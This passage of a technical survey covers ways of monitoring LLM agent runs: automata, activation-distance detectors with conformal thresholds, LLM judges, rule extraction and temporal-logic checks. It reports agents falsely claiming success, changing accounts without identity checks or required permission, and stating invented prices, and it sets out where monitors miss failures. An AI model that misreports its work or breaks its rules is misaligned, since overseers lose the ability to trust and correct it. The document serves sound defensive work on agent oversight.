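| Inductive miner | 1.00 | 0.10–0.46 |

The alpha miner's models could not reproduce the runs. The other two miners' models fitted well but had low precision, which Cho and colleagues take as a sign that they resemble flower models.

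Their conclusion that the directly-follows automata are more precise is less certain, because they measured precision in two different ways. For their automata, it is the share of shuffled or random runs that the automaton rejects. For the process-mining algorithms, it comes from conformance checking, where precision usually measures how much of the behaviour a model allows also occurs in the log. One common version steps through the logged runs, counts the activities the model allows next at each point, and calculates the share that some logged run took there.

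By this second measure, the inductive miner's model of the refund log has a precision of 0.99, while the directly-follows automaton has 0.76 before its rare transitions are removed. The inductive miner might not do better on the twelve collections, because the refund process is unusually orderly. The team could have compared the methods fairly by replaying the same shuffled runs through the Petri nets.

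### Failure prediction with and without labels

The fitness of a run does not by itself predict whether the agent succeeded, since its AUROC is about 0.50, which is chance. The logs contain failed runs, so the automata include the transitions in those runs too. For tau2-bench, Cho and colleagues built one automaton from the successful runs and another from the failed runs, and the two had the same structure. The failing agents made the same kinds of move as the successful ones, but in different proportions.

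The team also tested an anomaly score that it describes as unsupervised. The score combines the share of unknown steps with how unusual the run is in length, repetition, final state and time spent in each state. Its AUROC was 0.747 on SWE-agent and 0.653 on SWE-smith. With the share of unknown steps alone, the AUROC was 0.563 and 0.406, so most of the signal came from the other parts. The ten highest-scoring SWE-agent runs had all failed, but about 84% of the runs in that collection fail, so ten random runs would typically include eight or nine failures. On SWE-smith, only two of the top ten had failed, slightly fewer than the average for ten random runs.

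The best results came from a classifier that Cho and colleagues trained on runs labelled as successes or failures. Its inputs include how often a run visits each state, the length of the messages there, the share of errors, and several measures based on surprise. Its AUROC on held-out runs ranged from 0.703 on SWE-smith to 0.941 on tau2-bench telecom, and was 0.799 on SWE-agent. An operator without labelled failures cannot train this classifier, although the team suggests that 16 to 160 labelled runs may be enough.

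The automaton may contribute little to these scores. In a simpler comparison on SWE-agent, features based on the automaton's states gave an AUROC of 0.813, compared with 0.793 for features calculated directly from the sequence of activities. The classifiers also transferred less well between LLMs than the automata did. On tau2-bench, their average AUROC was 0.877 when training and test runs came from the same LLM and 0.786 when they came from different LLMs, and it fell to 0.54 for the worst pair.

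### An early warning that flags nearly every run

Cho and colleagues also tested a rule meant to stop failing agents early. It raises an alarm when the cycle rate, a measure of how much an agent repeats itself, exceeds 0.778 and the run has visited a minimum number of different states. On SWE-agent, the rule fired after 32% of the run on average, with a precision of 85.9% and a recall of 95.5%. Its F1 of 0.904 is lower than the 0.914 obtained by flagging every run, which scores well because so many runs in the collection fail.

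The precision and recall imply that the rule flagged about 84% of the successful runs, so stopping agents at its alarms would have interrupted most of the runs that were going to succeed. Cho and colleagues recognise that F1 is misleading here and prefer to report how well the automaton's features rank runs a quarter of the way through. On SWE-agent, the AUROC for this ranking was 0.66. On SWE-smith and tau2-bench retail, the rule's alarms were no more precise than random ones.

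A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more failures. The table shows results on SWE-agent for a rule that uses only the cycle rate, with false positive rates calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Alarm if the cycle rate exceeds | Failed runs flagged | Good runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 85% | 72% |
| 0.842 | 65% | 37% |
| 0.917 | 39% | 10% |
| 0.957 | 11% | 0% |

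The last row is based on only about 63 good runs, so the true false positive rate could still be several per cent.

Whether loops suggest failure or success depends on the application. Failed SWE-agent runs contain about twice as many loops as successful ones. On WebArena, successful runs contain more loops than failed ones (9.9 against 6.4 on average), perhaps because exploring a website involves going back and forth. An operator without labels who assumed that loops indicate failure would do worse than chance on WebArena.

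### Runs that stop too soon

Every state in these automata is a valid place to stop, so an automaton that accepts a run also accepts every beginning of it. This is useful for monitoring a run in progress, but it means the automaton doesn't detect runs that stop too early. If the refund agent reads the message, looks up the order and then stops without a reply, the run has a fitness of 1 and a surprise score of 0.52, which is lower than that of any complete run in the log.

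*OC-PM* (2022) gives the usual definition of a directly-follows graph, which includes both a start node and an end node. Treating the end of a run as one more activity would raise the unfinished refund run's score to 1.74, compared with 0.72 for variant 1. The harmless variant 3 would still score slightly higher, at 1.80.

The way a real run ends seems to help distinguish success from failure. In the SWE-agent collection, 94.8% of successful runs reach the step where the agent submits its solution, compared with 55.7% of failed runs. A measure of how unusual a run's final state is was also the strongest single part of the unsupervised score on that collection, with an AUROC of 0.711.

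## Agents that stop early without an error: distance from successful runs

An agent that stops too soon is hard to catch from its sequence of steps, because every step it took may be normal. Suppose a customer is owed a refund, and the refund agent reads the message, looks up the order, checks the policy and replies that a colleague will be in touch. Its trace is identical to that of variant 2, in which the agent rightly declines, so a detector that uses only activity names cannot tell them apart. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) built SILENT-Bench, a collection of such failures, and looked for signs of them in the numbers inside the LLM.

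### Omissions and harmful actions

SILENT-Bench uses the tasks of *τ-bench* (2024), the predecessor of tau2-bench. An agent serves simulated customers of an airline (50 tasks) or a shop (115 tasks) and can change a database of reservations or orders. A run succeeds if the database ends in the right state, whatever the agent told the customer. In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight LLM from 2024, attempted each task with four random seeds, for a total of 660 runs. Only 64 succeeded, 46 of the 200 airline runs and 18 of the 460 shop runs.

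Naagarajan and Streif divide the 596 failures into omissions, where the agent stops while the goal can still be achieved, and harmful actions, which make the goal impossible to achieve. Telling a customer to wait for a colleague is an omission, because somebody can still pay the refund. Paying a customer who was owed nothing is a harmful action. Run F, which skips the policy check, would count as a success if the refund was due.

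A program separates the two kinds by replay. It applies the correct actions to a fresh copy of the database to get the target state. It then checks, after each step of the failed run, whether the correct actions would still lead to that state. The decisive step is the one after which they no longer would. Only 66 of the 596 failures have a decisive step (56 of 154 for the airline and 10 of 442 for the shop), and the other 530 are omissions.

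The mix of failures depends heavily on the agent. On the airline tasks, replay found a decisive step in none of Mistral-Small-24B's 30 failures, but in 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's failures in a smaller experiment. In published tau2-bench runs by GPT-4.1, a stronger model, the share was 63% on the shop tasks and 87% on the telecom tasks. The comparison is loose because the benchmarks score runs differently, but it suggests that when more capable agents fail, it is more often by doing the wrong thing. Good results on SILENT-Bench mainly show that a detector can recognise when an agent gives up.

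Many omissions also end with the agent handing the customer to a human through a tool call. An operator can find every such call in an ordinary log, but the log does not show whether the agent should have solved the problem itself.

The lack of a decisive step also affects methods that try to name the step where a run went wrong. For an omission, SILENT-Bench counts the point where the agent gave up as that step, and this is nearly always at the end. A rule that always names the last step is therefore right 67% to 96% of the time for the two Llama agents, even though it ignores the run's contents. On the 38 failures with a confirmed decisive step that Naagarajan and Streif could use for this test, the best rule based only on position was right 44% of the time, compared with 43% for random guessing.

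### A distance for each step

When an LLM processes text, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each word or part of a word. The detector reads the activations of the model's last layer just before the agent chooses its next step. For Llama-3.1-8B this is a list of 4,096 numbers. From the successful runs, the method calculates the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of each number. A new step t with activations hₜ then has the distance

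zₜ = ‖(hₜ − μ) / σ‖ / √d

where d is the length of the list. Suppose there were only two numbers, with means 2 and 10 and standard deviations 1 and 5. A step with the activations (3, 5) is one standard deviation away from the mean in each, so its distance is √(1² + 1²)/√2 = 1. A step with (5, 10) is three standard deviations away in one number and none in the other, and has a distance of 3/√2, or about 2.1.

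A run's score is the largest distance among its steps, because Naagarajan and Streif reasoned that a run is only as normal as its least normal step. They chose this rule in advance and kept it, although it was best or tied for best on only 3 of the 13 data sets they scored. The average of the three largest distances often worked better.

SVDD also measures distance from a centre, but only once per run, on a summary of the whole run. An LLM's activations depend on the entire conversation so far, so unlike a state that records only the last activity, they could in principle reflect whether the agent has already checked the policy.

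In one failed run, the shop's agent tried to exchange items using the order number #W0000000, which it had never looked up. The call looked like a normal request, but the activations were far from those of successful runs. The detector performed less well on runs in which the agent handed the customer over immediately, since a single step gives it little to measure.

The agent computes these activations anyway, and scoring a run takes about a third of a millisecond. But the operator has to host the model and save the activations at every step, because ordinary logs do not contain them and commercial LLM providers usually do not give access to them.

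### A threshold that limits false alarms

The operator chooses α, the share of good runs that may raise an alarm. The threshold is then the (1 − α) quantile of the scores of known good runs, so setting it requires no faulty runs. With α = 10%, 90% of those good runs score at or below the threshold.

The reason this works is a simple argument about ranks. Suppose the operator has scores for 64 good runs, and another good run arrives from the same process. If nothing distinguishes the new run from the others in advance, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 65. The chance that it is among the six highest is 6/65, or 9.2%, so an alarm for those six places flags at most 10% of good runs on average. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study this kind of guarantee. If k of the n known good runs score at least as high as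 the new run, its conformal p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (n + 1)

and the detector raises an alarm if p ≤ α. The smallest possible value is 1/(n + 1), so an operator who wants to flag only 1% of good runs needs at least 99 of them.

The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of good runs the operator might have collected. For nine in ten sets of 64 independent runs, the true false positive rate would lie between about 4% and 16%. Bates and colleagues also derive stricter thresholds that hold for the set the operator actually has.

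Limiting the false alarm rate does not control which good runs raise alarms. If the threshold is set at α = 10% using the automaton's surprise scores for the ten refund runs, the legitimate run U raises an alarm and the faulty run F does not. If 3% of good runs are like U, a detector can flag all of them and still keep its overall false alarm rate below 10%. Naagarajan and Streif do not report how often good runs with new sequences raise an alarm.

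The rank argument also requires that the known good runs play no special role. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that the data for setting the threshold must be separate from the data for fitting the detector. In the procedure that Naagarajan and Streif propose for operators, the same successful runs supply the mean, the standard deviation and the threshold. These runs lie closer to a mean that they helped to determine, so the threshold comes out too low and more than α of new good runs will exceed it. The effect can be large in small samples. In an experiment with 21 successes, the AUROC was 0.842 when each success counted towards its own reference and 0.781 when it did not. (The main results below leave each run out of its own reference.)

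The guarantee no longer holds when legitimate behaviour changes. After an update, new good runs may all lie farther from the old mean, and any share of them can exceed the threshold. In LumiMAS, most good runs of the trip planner raised alarms after the planner gained a weather tool. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses the same method for two-armed robots and warns that worn hardware or changed surroundings can make the thresholds unreliable. The problem is milder for new tasks. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which also sets its thresholds on successful robot runs, says the guarantee holds only approximately for tasks outside the calibration data.

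Naagarajan and Streif tested one small change, making the airline agent's word choices more random. The AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.793 with the old reference and recovered to 0.814 with a new one. The old reference therefore still ranked runs almost as well, but the test did not measure how many more good runs exceeded the old threshold. Naagarajan and Streif advise operators to calibrate each application separately and recheck the calibration periodically, and say that a new agent needs a new reference.

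### Where the known successes come from

Like any one-class detector, this method needs reference runs that are known to have succeeded. In SILENT-Bench, a database check identifies both the 64 successes and the 596 failures, but an operator who had such a check for every run would not need a detector. In practice, confirmation might come only for some runs, and weeks later, from an audit or the absence of a customer complaint. If the confirmed runs are mostly simple cases, difficult requests that the agent handles well will look anomalous.

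Some of Llama-3.1-8B's 64 successes in this experiment may also be runs in which it gave up on a request that it should have refused anyway. Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, and the right outcome is then an unchanged database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks in τ-bench. Llama-3.1-8B passed fewer, 23% and 4%. The labels on failed runs can be wrong too. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a check of failed airline runs for cases where the agent followed the policy and the benchmark's answer was wrong.

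Naagarajan and Streif also tested the effect of including failed runs in the reference set. They added failures to the 21 successes from the smaller experiment until failures made up 30% of the set. The AUROC barely changed for activations (0.842 to 0.849) but fell from 0.857 to 0.753 for a text embedding. They explain that the activation reference averages over steps, and most steps in a failed run are normal.

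However, contamination also affects the threshold, and the AUROC does not measure this effect. With 21 good and 9 faulty runs in the reference, the 90% quantile is roughly the 27th lowest score. If faulty runs tend to score highest, the threshold will be a faulty run's score, and the detector will miss most similar failures. The size of the reference also affects the threshold. Five successful runs were enough for an AUROC above 0.8, but a new good run has a one in six chance of scoring higher than all five.

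### Activations and simpler signals

The main results compare the activations with signals from an ordinary log. The intervals are 95% confidence intervals, and the last two columns give the AUROC within each set of tasks.

| Signal | AUROC | Interval | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.787 | 0.708–0.857 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.652–0.777 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
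| Cycle detection | 0.670 | 0.592–0.750 | – | – |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 | 0.564–0.723 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Graph rarity | 0.619 | 0.565–0.670 | – | – |
| Text embedding | 0.551 | 0.480–0.624 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
| LLM judge | 0.433 | 0.358–0.501 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

Activations scored highest, and their advantage over transcript length and the text embedding was statistically significant. Naagarajan and Streif had planned both comparisons in advance. They report no test against the number of steps, which was the strongest simple signal, and its interval overlaps with that of the activations. On the airline tasks, the number of steps did almost as well (0.769) as the activations (0.783), which consist of 4,096 numbers per step. Most of the activations' advantage comes from the shop tasks, which had only 18 successful runs.

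Such a signal needs care because the link between transcript length and failure varies by task. Failing airline agents worked longer before they gave up, so long runs were suspicious. In the shop, failed runs were slightly shorter than successful ones, and flagging long runs did a little worse than guessing. Loops were similarly unreliable in Cho and colleagues' collections. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for LLM judges, reports that successful runs on desktop tasks usually have fewer steps than failed ones. The benchmark deliberately uses long successes and short failures so that judges cannot rely on length.

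Cycle detection and graph rarity are the signals most like the sequence methods of the earlier sections. The cycle detector looks for repeated tool calls and repeated text. Only 27% of the failed runs contained any repetition in their tool calls, compared with 14% of the successful ones. The graph detector records which tool follows which in the successful runs and counts unfamiliar pairs in a new run, much like the directly-follows automaton. It also measures immediate repetition. Both detectors gave weak results, as one would expect when an agent takes a few familiar steps and stops. Naagarajan and Streif rebuilt them from published descriptions, so the original systems might do better.

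The text embedding's AUROC was 0.805 when GPT-4o simulated the customer, but 0.547 when a local open-weight LLM did. The activations scored 0.781 and 0.810 respectively. A test with simulated customers may therefore be weak evidence of how well a text detector would work with real ones.

The judge, Mistral-Small-24B, classified 99% of the transcripts as failed runs. The failure probabilities it assigned were slightly higher on average for the successful runs, so they didn't help either. This was one model with one prompt, but judges also did badly in a larger study. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested five LLM judges with five prompts on tau2-bench runs by newer agents, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. No combination had an AUROC above 0.65, even when the judge received the full task specification.

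Advani looked in particular at false successes, in which the agent claims to have done something that the database does not show. These made up 616 of the 1,730 failures. Judges tended to believe a confident closing message whether or not it was true. In Abbasi and colleagues' experiments, an LLM monitor did much better on hijacked agents, but there the log contained an action that did not serve the user's request. When an agent leaves out an action, the judge would have to notice that it is missing.

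### Difficult requests or failed runs

An AUROC compares every failed run with every successful one, and most of these pairs involve different requests. A rule that flagged every shop run and no airline run would have an AUROC of 0.73 on SILENT-Bench, because 74% of the failures but only 28% of the successes come from the shop. That is higher than the AUROC of every signal in the table except the activations. The activations do equally well within each set of tasks, so they must reflect more than the difference between airline and shop runs.

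They could still reflect differences between tasks. Each task has four attempts, so a success can be compared with at most three failed runs of the same task, and at most 192 of the 38,144 pairs (0.5%) are such same-task comparisons. The AUROC could be nearly as high if the activations only showed whether a customer's request was hard for the agent, or whether it required a change to the database.

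Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, using collections where the same agent attempts each task several times. They scored each of the 80,036 SWE-agent runs by how often the same model failed the same task, without looking at the run itself. This score had an AUROC of 0.945, but within a task its AUROC is exactly 0.5 because every run gets the same score. On tau2-bench, a score based only on the other attempts at the same task had a median AUROC of 0.855.

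They then tested predictors based on the run itself, comparing only runs of the same task by the same model. Most were close to chance early in a run. The features of Cho and colleagues' automaton scored 0.507 after one turn. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, averaged 0.509 and 0.513 for two coding models. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports much higher figures for probes, up to 0.86 after one round, but Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues suggest that such early results may come from the difficulty of the task.

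Their study also casts doubt on predictions made a quarter of the way through a run, the point Cho and colleagues used. Nobody can locate that point until the run has ended, so measuring there reveals information about the run's final length. For the rebuilt automaton, the AUROC was 0.63 at the quarter mark and 0.57 after a fixed number of turns covering about the same share of the run.

These findings do not refute the SILENT-Bench result, because the probes learned from labelled failures and read at most the first ten turns, whereas the SILENT-Bench detector scores complete runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that the signal grows as a run proceeds. On the SWE-agent runs, the AUROC within a task rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. It was also higher for weaker models, which is another reason for caution about results from Llama-3.1-8B. SILENT-Bench has the repeated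 attempts needed to test its detector within tasks, though 64 successes would leave few pairs to compare.

The distinction matters less to an operator choosing which finished runs to read, since requests that the agent often gets wrong deserve attention. It matters a great deal for stopping an agent mid-run. In simulations with recorded coding runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that stopping runs early saved enough computation to be worthwhile only if the AUROC within a task was about 0.84 to 0.93.

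### Failures without any tool error

SILENT-Bench counts a failure as silent even if a tool returned an error during the run, as long as the run did not crash. An operator can find such errors in the log, and a rule that checked for them had an AUROC of 0.684 in the smaller experiment with 21 successes.

Naagarajan and Streif therefore also looked at runs without any tool error, pooling several experiments to get 73 failures and 62 successes. The AUROC was 0.624 for the activations, with an interval from 0.523 to 0.720, and 0.582 for the text embedding, with an interval that includes the chance level of 0.5. They consider 0.624 the fair result to report for failures that leave no surface signal.

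Most LLMs had too few successful runs on τ-bench to serve as a reference, so the tests on other models use easier tasks. In GSM8K, the agent solves school mathematics problems with a calculator, and in FinQA it answers questions about financial reports. Failures on these two tasks are wrong answers rather than omissions.

| Task and model | Runs (successes) | Transcript length | Text embedding | Activations |
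|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 100 (29) | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 1,319 (852) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K, Mistral-Small-24B | 300 (233) | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-32B | 300 (256) | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| FinQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 191 (58) | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| FinQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 191 (74) | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| FinQA, Mistral-Small-24B | 191 (97) | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

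Naagarajan and Streif point out that the activations did better than the text embedding in six of the seven rows. Compared with transcript length, which is trivial to measure, the activations did better in four rows, worse in two and the same in one. They did clearly better on the largest data set, which has 1,319 runs. The results suggest that activations often contain useful information about wrong answers, but an operator cannot assume that they will do better than transcript length on a given model and task.

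Operators without access to activations may not lose much in some applications. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) compared predictors that use only visible signals with methods that use a model's internal uncertainty, on two sets of website tasks. In all eight settings, the best visible signals did at least as well as the internal methods. When allowed to interrupt up to 20% of successful runs, the predictors caught about 44% of the failures. However, they had learned from labelled steps, which a one-class detector does not have.

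### When failures are rare

Nine out of ten runs in SILENT-Bench failed, and hardly any operator would keep such an agent in service. Suppose instead that an agent completes 10,000 runs and 1% of them are faulty. A detector flags 10% of the good runs and, by assumption, catches half of the faulty ones:

| | Runs | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Good | 9,900 | 990 | 8,910 |
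| Total | 10,000 | 1,040 | 8,960 |

Of the 1,040 alarms, 50 are real, a precision of 4.8%. A perfect detection rate would raise precision only to 9.2%, because the 990 false alarms would remain. For half of the alarms to be real at the assumed detection rate, the detector could flag no more than 50 good runs, or 0.5%. Setting a threshold that strict by the rank argument requires at least 199 known good runs.

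Naagarajan and Streif make the same calculation for a detector that adds up the activation score, the text embedding and the check for tool errors, after putting them on a common scale:

| Good runs flagged | Faulty runs caught | Precision if 5% fail | Precision if 1% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58% | 38% | 10% |
| 10% | 63% | 25% | 6% |

These figures come from the experiment with 21 successful runs, and the published precision implies that the method flagged one or two of them. The method set its threshold using the same 21 runs, so the 5% and 10% are targets, not independent measurements. The false positive rate on new successful runs could be considerably higher.

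They deal with the low precision by using the scores to rank runs for human review, and they set the threshold by how many runs the staff can read. If the 5% row held for the 10,000 runs, a reviewer who read the 553 highest-scoring ones would find about 58 of the 100 faulty runs. Reading 553 runs at random would turn up five or six. A ranking can make review about ten times as productive, even though nine out of ten of the selected runs are fine. The review is probably worth the effort when a missed failure is expensive, as with large refunds, but it may not be for coffee orders.

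Advani's results support this use of a detector. A simple classifier based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many false successes as the best LLM judge when both selected the same share of runs for review. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.83 on tasks absent from its training data. It was trained on labelled false successes, so an operator could train one only after reviewers had found enough examples.

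Human review also finds faults that nobody has written a check for. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) analyses eight weeks of incidents in an LLM agent system in regular use. The best detector was a person reading the output. Thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks prevented none of the new kinds of incident, although they blocked 87% from happening again.

Reviewers who read only the top-ranked runs will not learn which faulty runs the ranking misses. In the example, the 8,960 runs below the threshold contain 50 faulty ones, or about one in 180, so a small random sample from them would often contain none. Naagarajan and Streif add that somebody could misuse a detector that takes little compute to drop failing runs without reporting them. They recommend keeping the alarms in the audit trail, so that anyone who removes one leaves a record.

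## Customer-service agents: checking runs against their instructions

An operator can also check a run against the agent's instructions rather than compare it with earlier runs. A customer-service agent usually has a long prompt with rules such as "verify the customer's identity before changing the account". A run that follows all of them is acceptable even if no earlier run looked like it.

*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that uses LLMs to extract rules from an agent's prompt and to judge whether the agent followed them during a run. It needs the prompt, the tool descriptions and the full conversation, but no earlier runs or labels.

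### From a prompt to a list of rules

AgentPex derives six kinds of expectation:

| Kind | Example for an airline's agent |
|---|---|
| Output rules | give no subjective comments |
| Transition rules | do not write to the customer and call a tool in the same message |
| Forbidden pairs | tools that must never directly follow each other |
| Argument rules | a cancellation needs a reservation number |
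| Predicted plan | the tool calls that this customer's request should need |
| Predicted final state | which reservations should be cancelled at the end |

The first three come from the prompt and the tool descriptions. The LLM must extract only rules that the text states explicitly and return an empty list if there are none. For the airline, it found 68 output rules and 36 transition rules. Argument rules come directly from the tools' technical definitions.

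A simple program checks the forbidden pairs. For the other kinds, an LLM judge goes through the expectations, looks for the relevant steps, grades each violation by severity and gives a score from 0 to 100. AgentPex then combines the scores:

final score = min(lowest critical score, weighted average of all scores)

The scores for output rules and the predicted plan are always critical, so good results elsewhere cannot hide a serious failure in either.

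In one run, a customer with seven flight reservations asked the agent to find and cancel the duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two, and the benchmark gave the run full marks. AgentPex scored the run 85 because the agent had made subjective remarks, written to the customer while calling a tool, and not reloaded the reservations to confirm the cancellations had worked.

The complaint about reloading comes from the predicted plan. Under its instructions, the judge counts missing or reordered steps as discrepancies. If the LLM predicted (read, lookup, policy, reply) for the customer in run U, the judge would mark U down for checking the policy first. This part of AgentPex can therefore penalise legitimate unseen sequences, although the explicit rules do not.

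### Violations in successful runs

Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 tau2-bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, with GPT-5 mini as the extractor and judge. The benchmark checks the final database and what the agent told the customer. AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 (83%) of the 58 runs where Claude had a perfect benchmark result.

Many of these violations were probably harmless. Of the 723 that AgentPex recorded in Claude's runs, 449 were breaches of the rule against writing to the customer while calling a tool. Sharma and colleagues do not report how many of the 48 runs would remain if that rule were excluded. Some rarer violations were more serious. In seven instances, o4-mini made changes to an account without verifying the customer's identity.

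In another 11 instances, Claude did arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator tool. If the answer was right, it is debatable whether anything went wrong. Sharma and colleagues suggest that prompts should distinguish mandatory rules from advice. Claude's runs had about five violations each, and they warn that developers will start to ignore alarms if trivial violations appear next to serious ones.

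Checking runs against written rules can catch violations even when they are common. The most common violation occurred more than three times per run on average, so a detector that learned from Claude's runs would have treated it as normal.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, also found violations in successful τ-bench runs. Their LLM judge flagged 27% of GPT-5's successes and up to 78% of Mistral-Large-3's. They counted false statements, such as invented prices, as well as forbidden actions. They read all 131 flagged airline runs and confirmed about 94%.

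The problem persists in newer models. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), where agents act on behalf of patients, 921 of 1,974 runs reached every required outcome. In 254 of these, the agent broke a procedural rule, most often by acting without a permission it needed. Claude Opus 5 reached the required outcomes most often, but broke a rule in 36% of the runs where it did so, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

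AgentPex is less useful for finding runs that missed their goal. Its score for output rules had an AUROC of 0.680 against the benchmark's pass/fail results, and a threshold of 65 caught 48% of the failed runs. An agent can obey every output rule and still leave the database in the wrong state. Judging a run takes about nine LLM calls and 139 seconds and costs about 2 cents, so AgentPex is practical for reviewing finished runs but too slow to stop a refund before the agent issues it.

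### Errors in extraction and judgement

Sharma and colleagues checked small samples from the telecom runs by hand:

| Sample | Result |
|---|---|
| 13 runs flagged for breaking output rules | no false alarms |
| 10 extracted rules | 9 correct, 1 without its condition |
| 10 passages of the prompt | 9 covered, 1 formatting instruction missed |

These results are encouraging, but with only 13 flags, the true share of false alarms could be as high as about 20%. The team checked only two runs that the judge had passed, so the sample gives little information about missed violations.

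A rule extracted without its condition can cause many false alarms. If the prompt requires a manager's approval for refunds above 100 euros and the extracted rule omits the amount, every small refund without approval is flagged as a violation. Unlike a judge's mistake, which affects one run, a mistaken rule affects every run it applies to. *EDGEGEN* (2026) gives a real example in which the LLM read an airline's policy and extracted a rule that baggage must not exceed the free allowance, even though the policy lets customers pay for extra bags.

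Repeating the extraction can reveal unstable rules. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), 33 of 37 rules appeared in all five runs, including all 16 that an expert considered critical. However, an LLM may misread a sentence the same way every time, so someone who knows the policy still has to read the rules.

### "No refund before a policy check" in temporal logic

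A formal rule removes the uncertainty about the judge, because a program checking the rule always reaches the same verdict on the same run. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes a language for such rules, based on linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. One of these operators is W, or "weak until". In a finished run, φ W ψ means that φ holds at every step until ψ becomes true, or to the end of the run if ψ never does.

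The rule for the refund agent is:

(not refund) W policy

A program can check it one step at a time:

| Step | Run U | Rule | Run F | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read | still open | read | still open |
| 2 | policy | satisfied | lookup | still open |
| 3 | lookup | satisfied | refund | violated |
| 4 | reply | satisfied | reply | violated |

Run U passes and run F fails, as the operator wants. The result would be the same if the log contained no run like U, or a hundred runs like F. The "for ever" part covers runs in which the customer asks only for a delivery date. The agent answers without a policy check or a refund, so the rule holds to the end of the run. The ordinary "until" would flag these runs because it requires the policy check to happen eventually.

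Small differences in how a language defines its terms can change the verdict. In AgentLTL, the built-in condition Called(policy) is true at every step if the agent checks the policy anywhere in the run. If the rule used it in place of "policy", a finished run in which the agent paid first and checked afterwards would pass. Another built-in condition, Before(policy, refund), is false when there is no refund, so on its own it would flag run U. The two can be combined correctly:

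(not Called(refund)) or Before(policy, refund)

LLMs also make mistakes when they write such formulas. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that over 90% of the formulas from leading models have valid syntax, but many do not express the intended requirement. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) describes a case where GPT-4o treated "unless" as a simple negation. The refund rule has this form, since it forbids a refund unless the agent has checked the policy. In a set of failed translations, *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) found 32 cases where part of the requirement was missing and 23 where the formula could accept a violation.

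AgentLTL avoids the translation step because people write its rules directly. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that this takes experts' time and that they did not study what happens when the experts make mistakes.

### Faults that the rule does not cover

The refund rule forbids one thing and allows everything else, whereas a designed process model, like the one for the railway software, treats anything outside the design as a deviation. This helps with harmless surprises but leaves gaps:

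| New run | Verdict | What the operator wants |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup retried twice, then policy and reply | passes | pass |
| Policy check after the refund | fails | fail |
| Correct steps, but 500 euros paid instead of 50 | passes | fail |
| Correct steps, but the refund paid twice | passes | fail |
| Customer owed a refund, but told to wait for a colleague | passes | fail |

More rules could close these gaps. AgentLTL can refer to the data in a run, so a rule could require that no refund exceed the price returned by the lookup. Another could limit each run to one refund. But somebody has to think of these rules first, or a refund of the wrong amount will go undetected.

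The log must also contain the evidence that a rule needs. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested five general rules on recorded runs. Each rule required an earlier approval for some kind of risky action. The rules flagged 36 of 123 good runs (29.3%). The logs rarely recorded approvals, so the rules flagged almost any risky action. Similarly, if the refund agent read the policy but the log didn't record that step, the refund rule would flag every refund.

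### AgentLTL's benchmark

AgentLTL scores a run by the weight of the rules it breaks:

compliance = 1 − (weight of violated rules) / (weight of all rules)

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven LLMs on 12 types of workflow with loops, branches and lists. The tools perform integer arithmetic under neutral names such as "tool_a", so a program can carry out each procedure and record one correct run. The rules come from that run and fall into six layers: choice of branch, arguments given in the prompt, overall order, order of pairs, number of calls, and exact arguments. The two order layers and the call-count layer account for about 73% of the weight.

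Each LLM made 360 runs without intervention and another 360 with a monitor that checked every call before it took effect. The monitor blocked any call that was a violation and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged.

| LLM | Correct answers | Overall-order checks passed | Compliance | Compliance with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 99% | 62% | 0.91 | 0.90 |
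| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 15% | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 83% | 45% | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56% | 12% | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 51% | 29% | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43% | 69% | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 33% | 11% | 0.62 | 0.72 |

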